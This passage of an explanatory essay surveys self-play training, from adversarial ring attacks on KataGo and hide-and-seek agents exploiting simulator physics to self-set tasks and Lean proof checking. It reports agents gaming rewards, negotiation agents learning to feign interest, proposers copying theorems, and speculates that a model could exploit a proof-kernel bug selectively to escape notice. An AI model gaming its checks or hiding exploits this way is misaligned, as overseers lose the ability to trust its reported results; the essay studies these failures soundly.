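Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, met KataGo in a three-game match in July 2026. Shin received two free stones, worth a lead of about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to the *Yangcheng Evening News* report *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026), Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. Shin then won the third, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treated the result as a first. Shin needed a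 head start to win by ordinary good play, whereas Pelrine could give the AI a head start and still win by using the exploit.

The rules gave the right winner in every one of these games, so the scoring was not at fault. But correct scoring fixes a mistake only when an opponent exploits it, and self-play did not produce the games that would have exposed this one. KataGo trained against itself, and it had not learned that rings were vulnerable, so it was unlikely to attack them.

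### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had stopped winning. Training the adversary further, with about half the compute used for the original attack, brought its win rate back to 47% against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was a later version of KataGo with more than twice as much of this special practice. The second trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds, with each new defender training against the latest attacker. The third used a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the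 board from small neighbourhoods.

| Defence | Result of a new ring attack at 65,536 simulations per move |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions | Attacker won 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker won 42% |
| Transformer network | Attacker won 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. It is also easy to protect a program against any one fixed opponent, and the final defender from the nine-round experiment beat every earlier attacker. But it did not learn to stop ring attacks in general. New attackers won by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which would make little difference to a human defender. One of them, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 simulations, although its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096. A different attacker found a flaw in KataGo unrelated to rings, in which KataGo repeatedly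 gives away two stones for nothing.

Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. A program may never correct a bad habit if its opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way. The researchers suggest training against a more varied population or against far more attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

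Self-play agents in other games show related weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) lets an adversary delete some of an agent's legal actions at chosen moments, mostly in small poker games. Well-chosen deletions did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with more training. This is a harsher test than KataGo faced, because deleting actions changes the game, but it still suggests that these agents depend on a few critical actions.

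Despite this flaw, KataGo remains superhuman against almost everyone who plays it normally. The usual evidence of strength, a long run of wins against earlier versions and human experts, could not reveal the flaw. An opponent trained with different aims did reveal it, and training that opponent took computing power rather than expert judgment of KataGo's moves. In a game, then, the search for weaknesses can also proceed largely without people, though it is not yet complete.

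### Conventions that only copies share

In a cooperative game, a system can fail even when it has no weakness for an opponent to exploit. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine at random, and two copies of the resulting system earn 1.0. But two separately trained systems choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. Strangers who think about the problem should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

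The standard complex test is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must use a limited supply of hints to build stacks worth up to 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves, but 2.52 when paired with each other. For example, one agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

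Their remedy, other-play, uses the fact that Hanabi stays the same game if the colours change places. During training, each agent meets its partner under a random relabelling $\phi$ of the colours, and the objective becomes

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[ J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \right]$$

where $J$ is the team's expected score. A private code that depends on one colour meaning one thing no longer pays. Combined with an extra training task about which cards are playable, other-play raised the score between separately trained agents to 22.07. In games with 20 members of a board-game club, the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points and the best available self-play bot 9.15.

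Relabelling works only where the designers know the symmetries, and it doesn't prevent other private codes. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that other-play agents in three-player Hanabi still scored 23.98 points with themselves but only 17.36 with agents from separate runs. Agents trained with the paper's own method, which discourages them from reading hidden meanings into each other's moves, scored lower with themselves, at 20.52, but almost as well with agents from separate runs, at 20.41.

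Agents from separate runs of the same code differ less than agents from two companies would, since the companies would write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained 22 variants of an other-play program for Yokai, another cooperative card game, and compared the 11 variants whose agents scored well enough when playing with their own copies. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This supports the usual test of pairing agents from separate runs, though only for one method in one game.

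The newest results come from language models that write the player as an ordinary computer program. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to write programs that would cooperate well with strangers, and let them test each draft only against copies of itself. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, players trained by ordinary self-play scored 172 points with copies of themselves and 36 with a separately trained partner. Fable's programs scored 200 and 196.

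Such models have read a lot of human writing, which may give independent runs the shared background that the levers lack. Memory of the test seems unlikely to explain everything, since Astra could not name any of the game's six standard kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. But ability alone was not enough. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the highest score with a copy, stronger models found better private codes, which widened the gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners.

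Researchers combined human conventions with self-play in the card game Hanabi. A model called Astra turned a written guide to human players' conventions into a program, and a neural network then trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's moves. The network scored 24.28 when paired with itself and 24.14 when paired with a network from a separate training run. With bots trained on human games, it scored 21.75, compared with 13.60 for standard self-play. The network became skilled at using the conventions through self-play, but people had to supply them.

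### Diplomacy and the pull of human play

Noam Brown gives Diplomacy, which mixes cooperation with rivalry, as an example of a game in which self-play struggled. In 2021 a Facebook team that included Brown trained an agent called DORA, without human data, to play the version without messages. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, where the minimax guarantee applies. In the seven-player game, it did badly when the other players were agents that had started from human games, and those agents did badly when the other players were copies of DORA. Each kind of agent had learned a workable way to play that depended on the others playing the same way.

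The team's later agents kept self-play but penalised strategies for straying from human ones. In simplified form, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\pi)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a model that imitates human players, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the agent's choices differ from that model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants in 2022, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, finished first and third on an Elo-style rating. Cicero, which could also negotiate in English, scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games that year. The human data acted less as a source of skill than as a record of what other players would expect.

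### Drifting away from human language

Language is a set of conventions, so self-play can change it. In 2017 Facebook researchers trained agents on *Deal or No Deal*, a game in which two players divide some books, hats and balls by chatting. Each item has a private value for each player, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. When the agents practised on each other for points alone, their messages stopped following normal English. In transcripts that newspapers later printed, one agent repeated "to me" over and over. The score did not depend on whether a person could understand the messages. The researchers alternated self-play with training on human dialogues to keep the agents' language close to human English. They also found that the agents had learned to feign interest in items they did not want.

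*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* returned to the game in 2024 with GPT-3.5, a model that already spoke fluent English. If the items that the two players receive are worth $X$ and $Y$ to them, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the players are a team, with $\lambda = 0$ each is rewarded only for its own items, and with $\lambda = -1$ the game is zero-sum. In each round the model played 500 games against itself and then trained on the dialogues that scored above average.

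| Objective | With a copy, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Self-interested ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Zero-sum ($\lambda = -1$) | Always averages 0 | Not tested; no gain against GPT-4 |

Contrary to the theory, the model improved in the games that carry no guarantee and failed in the zero-sum game, which does carry one. A game with a clear winner can still be useless for training. The zero-sum version gave the model very little to learn because any deal that leaves one player ahead leaves the other equally far behind. The player who would lose should therefore refuse, and talking cannot help.

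The model kept using English this time, though its vocabulary shrank when the players were self-interested. Ten rounds may have been too few for a private code to form. Messages that misstated values or contradicted earlier ones fell from 27% to 6% in self-interested games and from 24% to 4% in cooperative ones. The gains were less impressive than they look, because the model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but not to negotiate. It reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games at the start and in more than 90% by the end. But among self-interested games with people that ended in agreement, scores did not rise with training.

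### When the rules are the flaw

In 2019 OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world of walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' score was the reverse. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over using ramps, and the hiders began to lock the ramps away first. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) calls this an artificial arms race.

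After about 380 million games of hide-and-seek, the seekers surprised the designers by climbing onto a box and riding it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself forward even when its feet were off the ground, and the box moved with it. In other versions, hiders shoved ramps through the outer walls, where no seeker could use them. When leaving the play area carried no penalty, some hiders took a box and kept running.

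KataGo's weakness survived because no opponent in training attacked it. In hide-and-seek, intense competition between the agents exposed flaws in the simulated physics, and the reward reinforced exploits that won games. More self-play would not have corrected the physics. The designers had to notice that the agents were no longer playing hide-and-seek, and then change the simulator or the penalties.

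People, then, have to define three things before a game can train a system. They write the rules, which set out what each player may do and what happens next. They decide what counts as winning, down to details such as whether hopeless stones still score when a game of Go ends. They also limit what can happen in the game. OpenAI Five's designers restricted it to 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters, and most versions of Go forbid repeating an earlier position, because players could otherwise repeat the same moves forever. Go players had many centuries to find and fix gaps in these definitions. Someone who invents a game to teach a model medicine or policy would have to get all three right from the start, with the model searching for gaps from its first day of training.

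## Systems that set their own tasks

A model that learns to write programs or prove theorems has no opponent to keep its training hard, so if people stop setting its exercises, it has to set its own. Premise 2 is that it can keep doing this. The difficulty is to keep producing exercises that teach the model something its developers want it to learn.

### The loop in Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, made one language model both proposer and solver and had it practise on short Python programs. Each task comes from a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The solver sees part of this triple and has to supply the rest. Take a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates:

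- In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input [3, 1, 3] and predicts the output, [1, 3].
- In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output [1, 3] and looks for an input. Any input that works is correct, so both [1, 3] and [3, 1, 1] would pass.
- In an induction task, it sees a few inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and writes a program. The program must also give the right outputs for inputs that the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

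The loop has four steps.

1. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a banned package that could harm the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the interpreter's output becomes the correct answer, and the task goes into the store.
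3. The solver attempts the task several times, and the interpreter marks each attempt.
4. The update adjusts the model for both roles at once. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same type of task, which makes six separate averages.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The solver's reward is 1 for a right answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer gets the common difficulty reward, which is one minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds.

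| Successes in eight attempts | Average solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer's reward is highest when the solver gets a task right once in eight attempts, but aiming for that rate is risky. If the solver's true chance of success is 1/8, it will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time, and the proposer will get no reward. For a true chance $q$, the expected reward is $(1-q) - (1-q)^8$, which is largest when $q$ is about 0.26. To keep the solver's success rate near this optimum of about one in four, the proposer has to set harder tasks as the solver improves.

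Zhao and colleagues tested the results on standard programming and mathematics problems, with equal weight for the two subjects.

| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The best comparable 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. Absolute Zero practised only on programs, but most of its gain came in mathematics. On the programming tests alone, it led the best rival by just 0.3 points. The method's results also depend on the starting model. Llama gained 3.2 points from self-play, compared with 4.5 from ordinary training on human problems.

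Much of the improvement does not seem to come from learning to set better tasks. In a test with the general-purpose Qwen model, the full system raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, without the proposer's reward, the average still reached 45.4. It fell more, to 43.8, when they removed the earlier tasks that the proposer reads before writing a new one. *CompassPlay* reports a similar comparison with the 7-billion Coder model, in which the proposer's reward added about 2 points on programming tests and nothing on mathematics (47.7 with it, 48.0 without), though there was only one run without the reward.

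*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025), an independent study, confirmed that the proposer's tasks get harder over training and found that the model's outputs become less varied. Chae and colleagues then changed the reward to peak when the solver succeeds half the time, which is when it should have the most to learn from comparing right and wrong answers. With this finer control of difficulty, final accuracy fell by 2%.

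### Hard problems that teach nothing

A success rate measures only difficulty, so Absolute Zero gives the same reward for an arbitrary chain of arithmetic as for an equally hard lemma that many proofs depend on.

Some theory supports unlimited task-setting. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network and let the proposer move at random from one theorem to its neighbours. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. But this count gives contrived theorems the same weight as important ones. Chen and Li acknowledge that proposers in practice drift towards artificially complex theorems, and suggest a measure of diversity to counteract this.

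Bailey and colleagues at Stanford measured usefulness by counting how many problems the system ever solved from a fixed list of 3,323, ranging from school to undergraduate level. By this measure, a practice problem is useful if it helps the solver prove something on the list. Their method, self-guided self-play, starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. The copies serve as a solver, a proposer, and a Guide that scores the proposer's work.

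In every round, the solver makes eight attempts at each listed problem and at each new practice problem. The Guide compares each practice problem with the unsolved one behind it and gives three marks: relevance, from 0 to 5; complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4; and redundancy, which is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. They combine into

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy}))$$

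except that a complexity of 3 or 4 always gives zero. The proposer's reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

Here $R_{\text{solve}}$ is the same difficulty reward as in Absolute Zero, except that the easiest 30% of problems in the round also earn zero. Suppose the solver proves a practice problem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The reward is $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$. A problem that combines unrelated alternatives, and that the solver proves once in eight attempts, would earn 0.875 for difficulty, but its complexity score of 4 would make its total reward zero.

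The Guide's standards came from people. Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's problems during a long trial run and adjusted the Guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new kind of flaw. Nobody had to read the practice problems in the main run, but it still relied on these earlier human judgments about what makes a problem bad.

### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

The main experiment ran for much longer than earlier ones, with more than 200 rounds and over 6 billion tokens (word fragments) of output. For comparison, Bailey and colleagues trained the same solver with plain reinforcement learning on the listed problems alone. After 4 million attempted proofs, plain reinforcement learning had solved 1,977 of the 3,323 problems. Self-guided self-play solved almost 10% of the other 1,346 within about 8 million attempts. That figure slightly overstates self-play's advantage, because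 the group includes only problems that plain reinforcement learning had failed to solve, and self-play had twice as many attempts.

To compare the methods more fairly, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of problems solved after $C$ attempts, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is where the curve has climbed halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. The projected ceiling for self-guided self-play is 67.1%, about 7 points higher than for plain reinforcement learning. Self-play passed the projected ceiling for plain reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied by only about 1.1 points, so the fitting is unlikely to explain the 7-point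 difference.

After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter system had also solved more of the list than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover solves in four tries per problem (pass@4). However, the small system's total includes every problem it solved at any time during training, and by then it had made more than a thousand attempts at each. It had also practised on the same problems. The result shows that long self-play can make up for a large gap in model size on a chosen list, but not that the small model would do better on new problems.

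Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Problems solved | Practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Projected ceiling of 67.1% | Stay about as simple as those on the list |
| No Guide | Projected ceiling of 65.5% | Become long and contrived |
| Proposer frozen at its starting ability | Fewer than without the Guide, more than plain reinforcement learning | The solver soon masters them |
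| No Guide, and the proposer never sees the listed problems | No more than plain reinforcement learning | Plentiful and hard, but of no use for the list |

Without the Guide, over 80% of the practice problems ended up with either-or conclusions ("A or B or C"), compared with under 10% on the original list. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. This began after about 4 million attempts, when the number of provable practice problems also rose sharply. A researcher who watched only the supply of suitable tasks would have thought that training was improving.

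Removing the Guide hurt performance less than these problems might suggest. It lowered the projected ceiling by 1.6 points, not far above the 1.1-point uncertainty in the fit, although the version with the Guide was also ahead at every stage of training. Showing the proposer an unsolved problem before it writes its own seems to matter more, since self-play had no advantage left when both this step and the Guide were removed.

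The frozen proposer failed because it kept writing the same range of problems. Once the solver had learned them, it ran out of useful practice. Absolute Zero's performance fell only slightly when Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding its proposer, but its proposer and solver share one network, so the proposer still changed whenever the solver learned.

The way the solver is trained can also undermine self-play. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a popular method that compares answers within a group, its proofs quickly lost variety. It then solved each problem on nearly every attempt or on none. The proposer got no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than CISPO without self-play. The main run avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time.

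One piece of evidence suggests that the practice problems helped. For the last 300 problems the system solved, the share of rounds with a suitable practice problem rose as the solution got closer. Helpful practice problems would produce this pattern, but a solver that was improving for some other reason probably would too.

### Rewarding usefulness more directly

The most direct way to test a task is to train the solver on it and see whether the solver improves. The SOAR method does this with temporary copies of the solver, but it takes a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*, a reimplementation of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 training steps, while CompassPlay's own method used 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps.

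CompassPlay estimates the improvement instead. It relies on gradients, which record how a model's error on some problem would respond to a small change in each parameter. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the solver's error on a set of reference problems and $g_{\text{ref}}$ its gradient. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient for a newly proposed task $x$. If the solver took a small training step of size $\eta$ on $x$, its error on the reference problems would fall by approximately

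$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta\, g(x)) \approx \eta\, \langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The inner product on the right is large when both gradients point in a similar direction, so that practice on $x$ also helps with the reference problems. It is also large when $g(x)$ is merely long, so CompassPlay divides by the lengths and rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between them:

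$$r(x) = \frac{\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

For programming tasks, the reference set was 32 competition mathematics problems with known solutions. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, the cosine reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics over three runs. But each step took longer, and when both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, the lead was about 1 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. The method also needs those 32 solutions, which reintroduces a little human-made material into a loop meant to use none.

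In Lean, CompassPlay used no outside solutions. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, with the old theorem's proof as the reference. The proposer could easily match this reference by copying the old theorem, and 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies by round 75. In an earlier check, 78% differed from the original only in their names. Multiplying the reward by a novelty factor, which falls to zero for a proposal that shares all its words with the original, kept copying below 0.5% from round 60 on.

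With that correction, CompassPlay solved 2,031 of Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 problems after 150 rounds, while a system trained with a plain difficulty reward solved 2,010. CompassPlay reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each was run only once, so the difference of 21 problems could be luck. The set-up also differed from the Stanford one because it showed the proposer theorems that had already been solved instead of unsolved ones. Novelty alone, without the cosine, did worse than the difficulty reward.

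*Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play* applies self-play to a single hard problem from a user. The model practises on tasks that it sets itself, then returns to the original problem. On a selection of programming problems, this raised average accuracy over eight attempts by 35 percentage points, even with no checker for the target problem. Because the practice is aimed at the user's problem, the proposer does not have to decide what is worth learning. The method stopped working when the starting model almost never produced a correct answer, which suggests that self-set practice does more to help a model find answers it can already occasionally produce than to expand what it can solve.

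*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* treats task-setting as a competitive game in which one model plays both proposer and solver, and the proposer is rewarded when the solver does badly. The method improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at following instructions, mathematics and programming without any added data. But rewarding the proposer for the solver's failures encourages it to write pointless hard tasks, as in Noam Brown's objection, and a result from one 3-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about a long run. *SPADE* (2026) widens the range of tasks by having the proposer write whole executable environments, but someone or something still has to decide which environments are worth training on.

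### What happens in longer runs

Absolute Zero's results hinted at a limit. The 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones were still improving. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran a similar loop with a 4-billion-parameter model for up to 700 steps. Its accuracy at predicting what a program would print rose from 14% to about 71%. Accuracy rose quickly until step 160, while the proposer was still finding new tasks, and more slowly until step 440, as the solver went over stored tasks again. After that, it stopped rising. Late in such a run, fewer than 1% of new proposals were still fit for training.

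Pu and colleagues also switched off the filter that rejects faulty programs. Accuracy on the Python tasks fell below 1%, far under its starting level, whichever reward they used. This happened even though an interpreter marked every answer. The proposer began to write programs whose output changed from run to run, for instance because Python had stored the items of a set in a different order, and such tasks have no stable right answer. Absolute Zero runs each program twice, and the whole loop can depend on this seemingly minor precaution.

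A decline can follow the plateau. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. All six improved, levelled off and then got worse. To detect the turn early, the researchers trained a small language model on the tasks and answers of one round, $\mathcal{D}_{t-1}$, and measured how much worse it predicted those of the next, $\mathcal{D}_t$:

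$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the small model's average prediction error. When $C_t$ is close to zero, the new round contains almost nothing that the previous one did not. In all six methods it had fallen to a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping soon after that signal raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

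Some of the six methods take the model's most common answer as correct, so wrong answers may explain part of their decline. Absolute Zero also declined, even though it gets its answers from an interpreter. The measure would count nonsense as new, because nonsense is also hard to predict. It can show that a system has run out of new material, but not whether new material is useful.

The shortage of variety starts with the model. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models to invent 1,000 tasks each without examples. DeepSeek-V4 produced the most varied tasks, scoring about 12 on a standard measure that estimates the number of distinct kinds of item in a collection. With an existing set of tasks as a starting point, the best score was 29. The tasks invented without examples also clustered in different areas for each model, presumably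 because of its original training data. In the same paper, two mathematics models that trained on their own answers improved for three rounds, then improved little or got worse.

Some systems that set their own tasks have kept improving, which suggests that such loops don't always fail early. *SCOPE* (2026) covers open-ended work such as research reports and planning. Its average score rose in each of six rounds, from 37.7 to 44.8, though the gains shrank from about 2 points a round to 0.4. *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, reports steady improvement through ten rounds, while two similar systems, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked after two. However, ten rounds may be too few to reveal a plateau.

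### Whether anything bounds the learning

Bailey and colleagues say that "in principle, nothing bounds" learning through self-play. No experiment with language models has shown this. The best evidence is their own run, in which the model was still solving new problems after about 8 million attempts. But the run used a fixed list of problems, and the curve they fitted always has a ceiling, so neither could have shown unlimited growth. They did show that a better way of choosing tasks can raise the ceiling and delay the plateau.

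The self-play system made eight million attempts, more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero made during its training, but it was far smaller. The other long runs described here used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a 200-step run of Absolute Zero's method took only 71 GPU-hours in the CompassPlay experiments. The plateau may come later for the leading companies' larger models, because larger models gained more from Absolute Zero, and Bailey and colleagues expect a larger proposer to write better problems. However, they did not vary the size of their own model. They also doubt that a fixed Guide will be enough for the hardest problems, because the intermediate problems that help the solver will change as it improves.

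The longest successful run also took its goal from outside the system, in this case from 3,323 problems and a description of what makes a practice problem bad. When Wang and colleagues added outside problems to a loop that had stopped finding anything new, accuracy rose by another 2 points. Pu and colleagues likewise recommend adding outside tasks from time to time. For now, the evidence supports premise 2 for systems that work for a few hundred rounds towards goals set by people. There is much less support for it in the case of a system that has to decide for itself what is worth learning.

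## Answers checked by proof software and program tests

Even with an endless supply of useful tasks, a system will learn the wrong things if its answers are scored incorrectly. Premise 3 requires the score to remain accurate while the system trains hard to raise it. Outside games, the best candidates for such a score come from proof assistants and from software that tests programs by running them. Both are external to the system being trained, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being persuasive.

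### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements together with their proofs. Here is a very small theorem:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by omega
```

The text before `:=` states that two natural numbers have the same sum in either order, and the rest is the proof. `omega` calls a tactic, a program that looks for proofs of simple facts about whole numbers. Lean turns the proof it finds into a chain of elementary steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows a fixed set of logical rules.

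*Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describes a design in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs, whether a professor, a tactic or an AI found them. If one step in ten million is wrong, the kernel rejects the whole proof, so a person can rely on an accepted proof without reading it.

That person still has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of assumptions. A theorem about prime numbers means little if the file defines "prime" as "odd". The assumptions are easier to inspect, because Lean can print every axiom a proof uses, and ordinary proofs use at most three standard ones. If an author leaves a gap by writing `sorry`, it appears in the list as an extra axiom.

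The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the AI submits a second file with the proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, confirms that the two statements and all their definitions match exactly, and checks the axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independently written kernels. A pass can then mislead only if the tool or its sandbox is faulty, all the kernels share a bug, Lean's logic is unsound, or the trusted statement does not mean what people think it means.

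In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the bug allowed a proof of any statement, even when the user ran comparator. An independent kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. According to the post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the formal report.

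A model that found a bug in the proof checker's kernel during training could earn full marks for proving any statement and its negation. Developers would probably notice a sudden run of perfect scores, but they might miss a model that used the bug only on its hardest problems. Running several kernels makes this much less likely, because a false proof has to pass all of them.

### How AlphaProof trains

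DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the AlphaZero method to Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the main steps.

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) puts the resulting training set at 80 million statements, which is dozens of versions per problem on average.
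2. A second network searches for a proof or a disproof of each statement. As *AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a team member's blog post, explains, each move in the search is a tactic. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that must all hold, so the search values that branch by its hardest part. Proof by induction, for instance, leaves a starting case and a step from each number to the next, and proving only the first achieves nothing.
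3. Lean checks each finished proof. The network trains on the correct ones, which helps it with harder problems.
4. Faced with a very hard problem, the system writes variations of it and trains on those until it can solve the original.

By the definition used here, only the fourth step is clearly self-play, because the problems in the first three came from people.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The systems had an advantage over the contestants because they took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand for the systems.

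Hand translation mattered in the contest because a correct proof of the wrong statement earns no points. Translation errors do much less harm in training, where at worst they waste some practice. A mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the proof software can still mark a successful attempt correctly.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points within the contest's time limits, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which suggests that a model can reach this level without proof software, but it also meant that former medallists had to mark the answers.

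### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Schaul offered as a distant goal for a closed system, is now a theorem. It sets a very tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note about a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

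The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof the next day. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how they worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

- Does the statement say the right thing? Alpöge had used the definition already in Mathlib, which specialists had examined many times.
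- Does all the code compile? Dozens of people ran it, each needing about 100 gigabytes of memory, and their exported proofs were identical.
- Has anything hidden in the code changed the meaning? Volunteers restated the hypothesis in a fresh file that imported only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that it matched.
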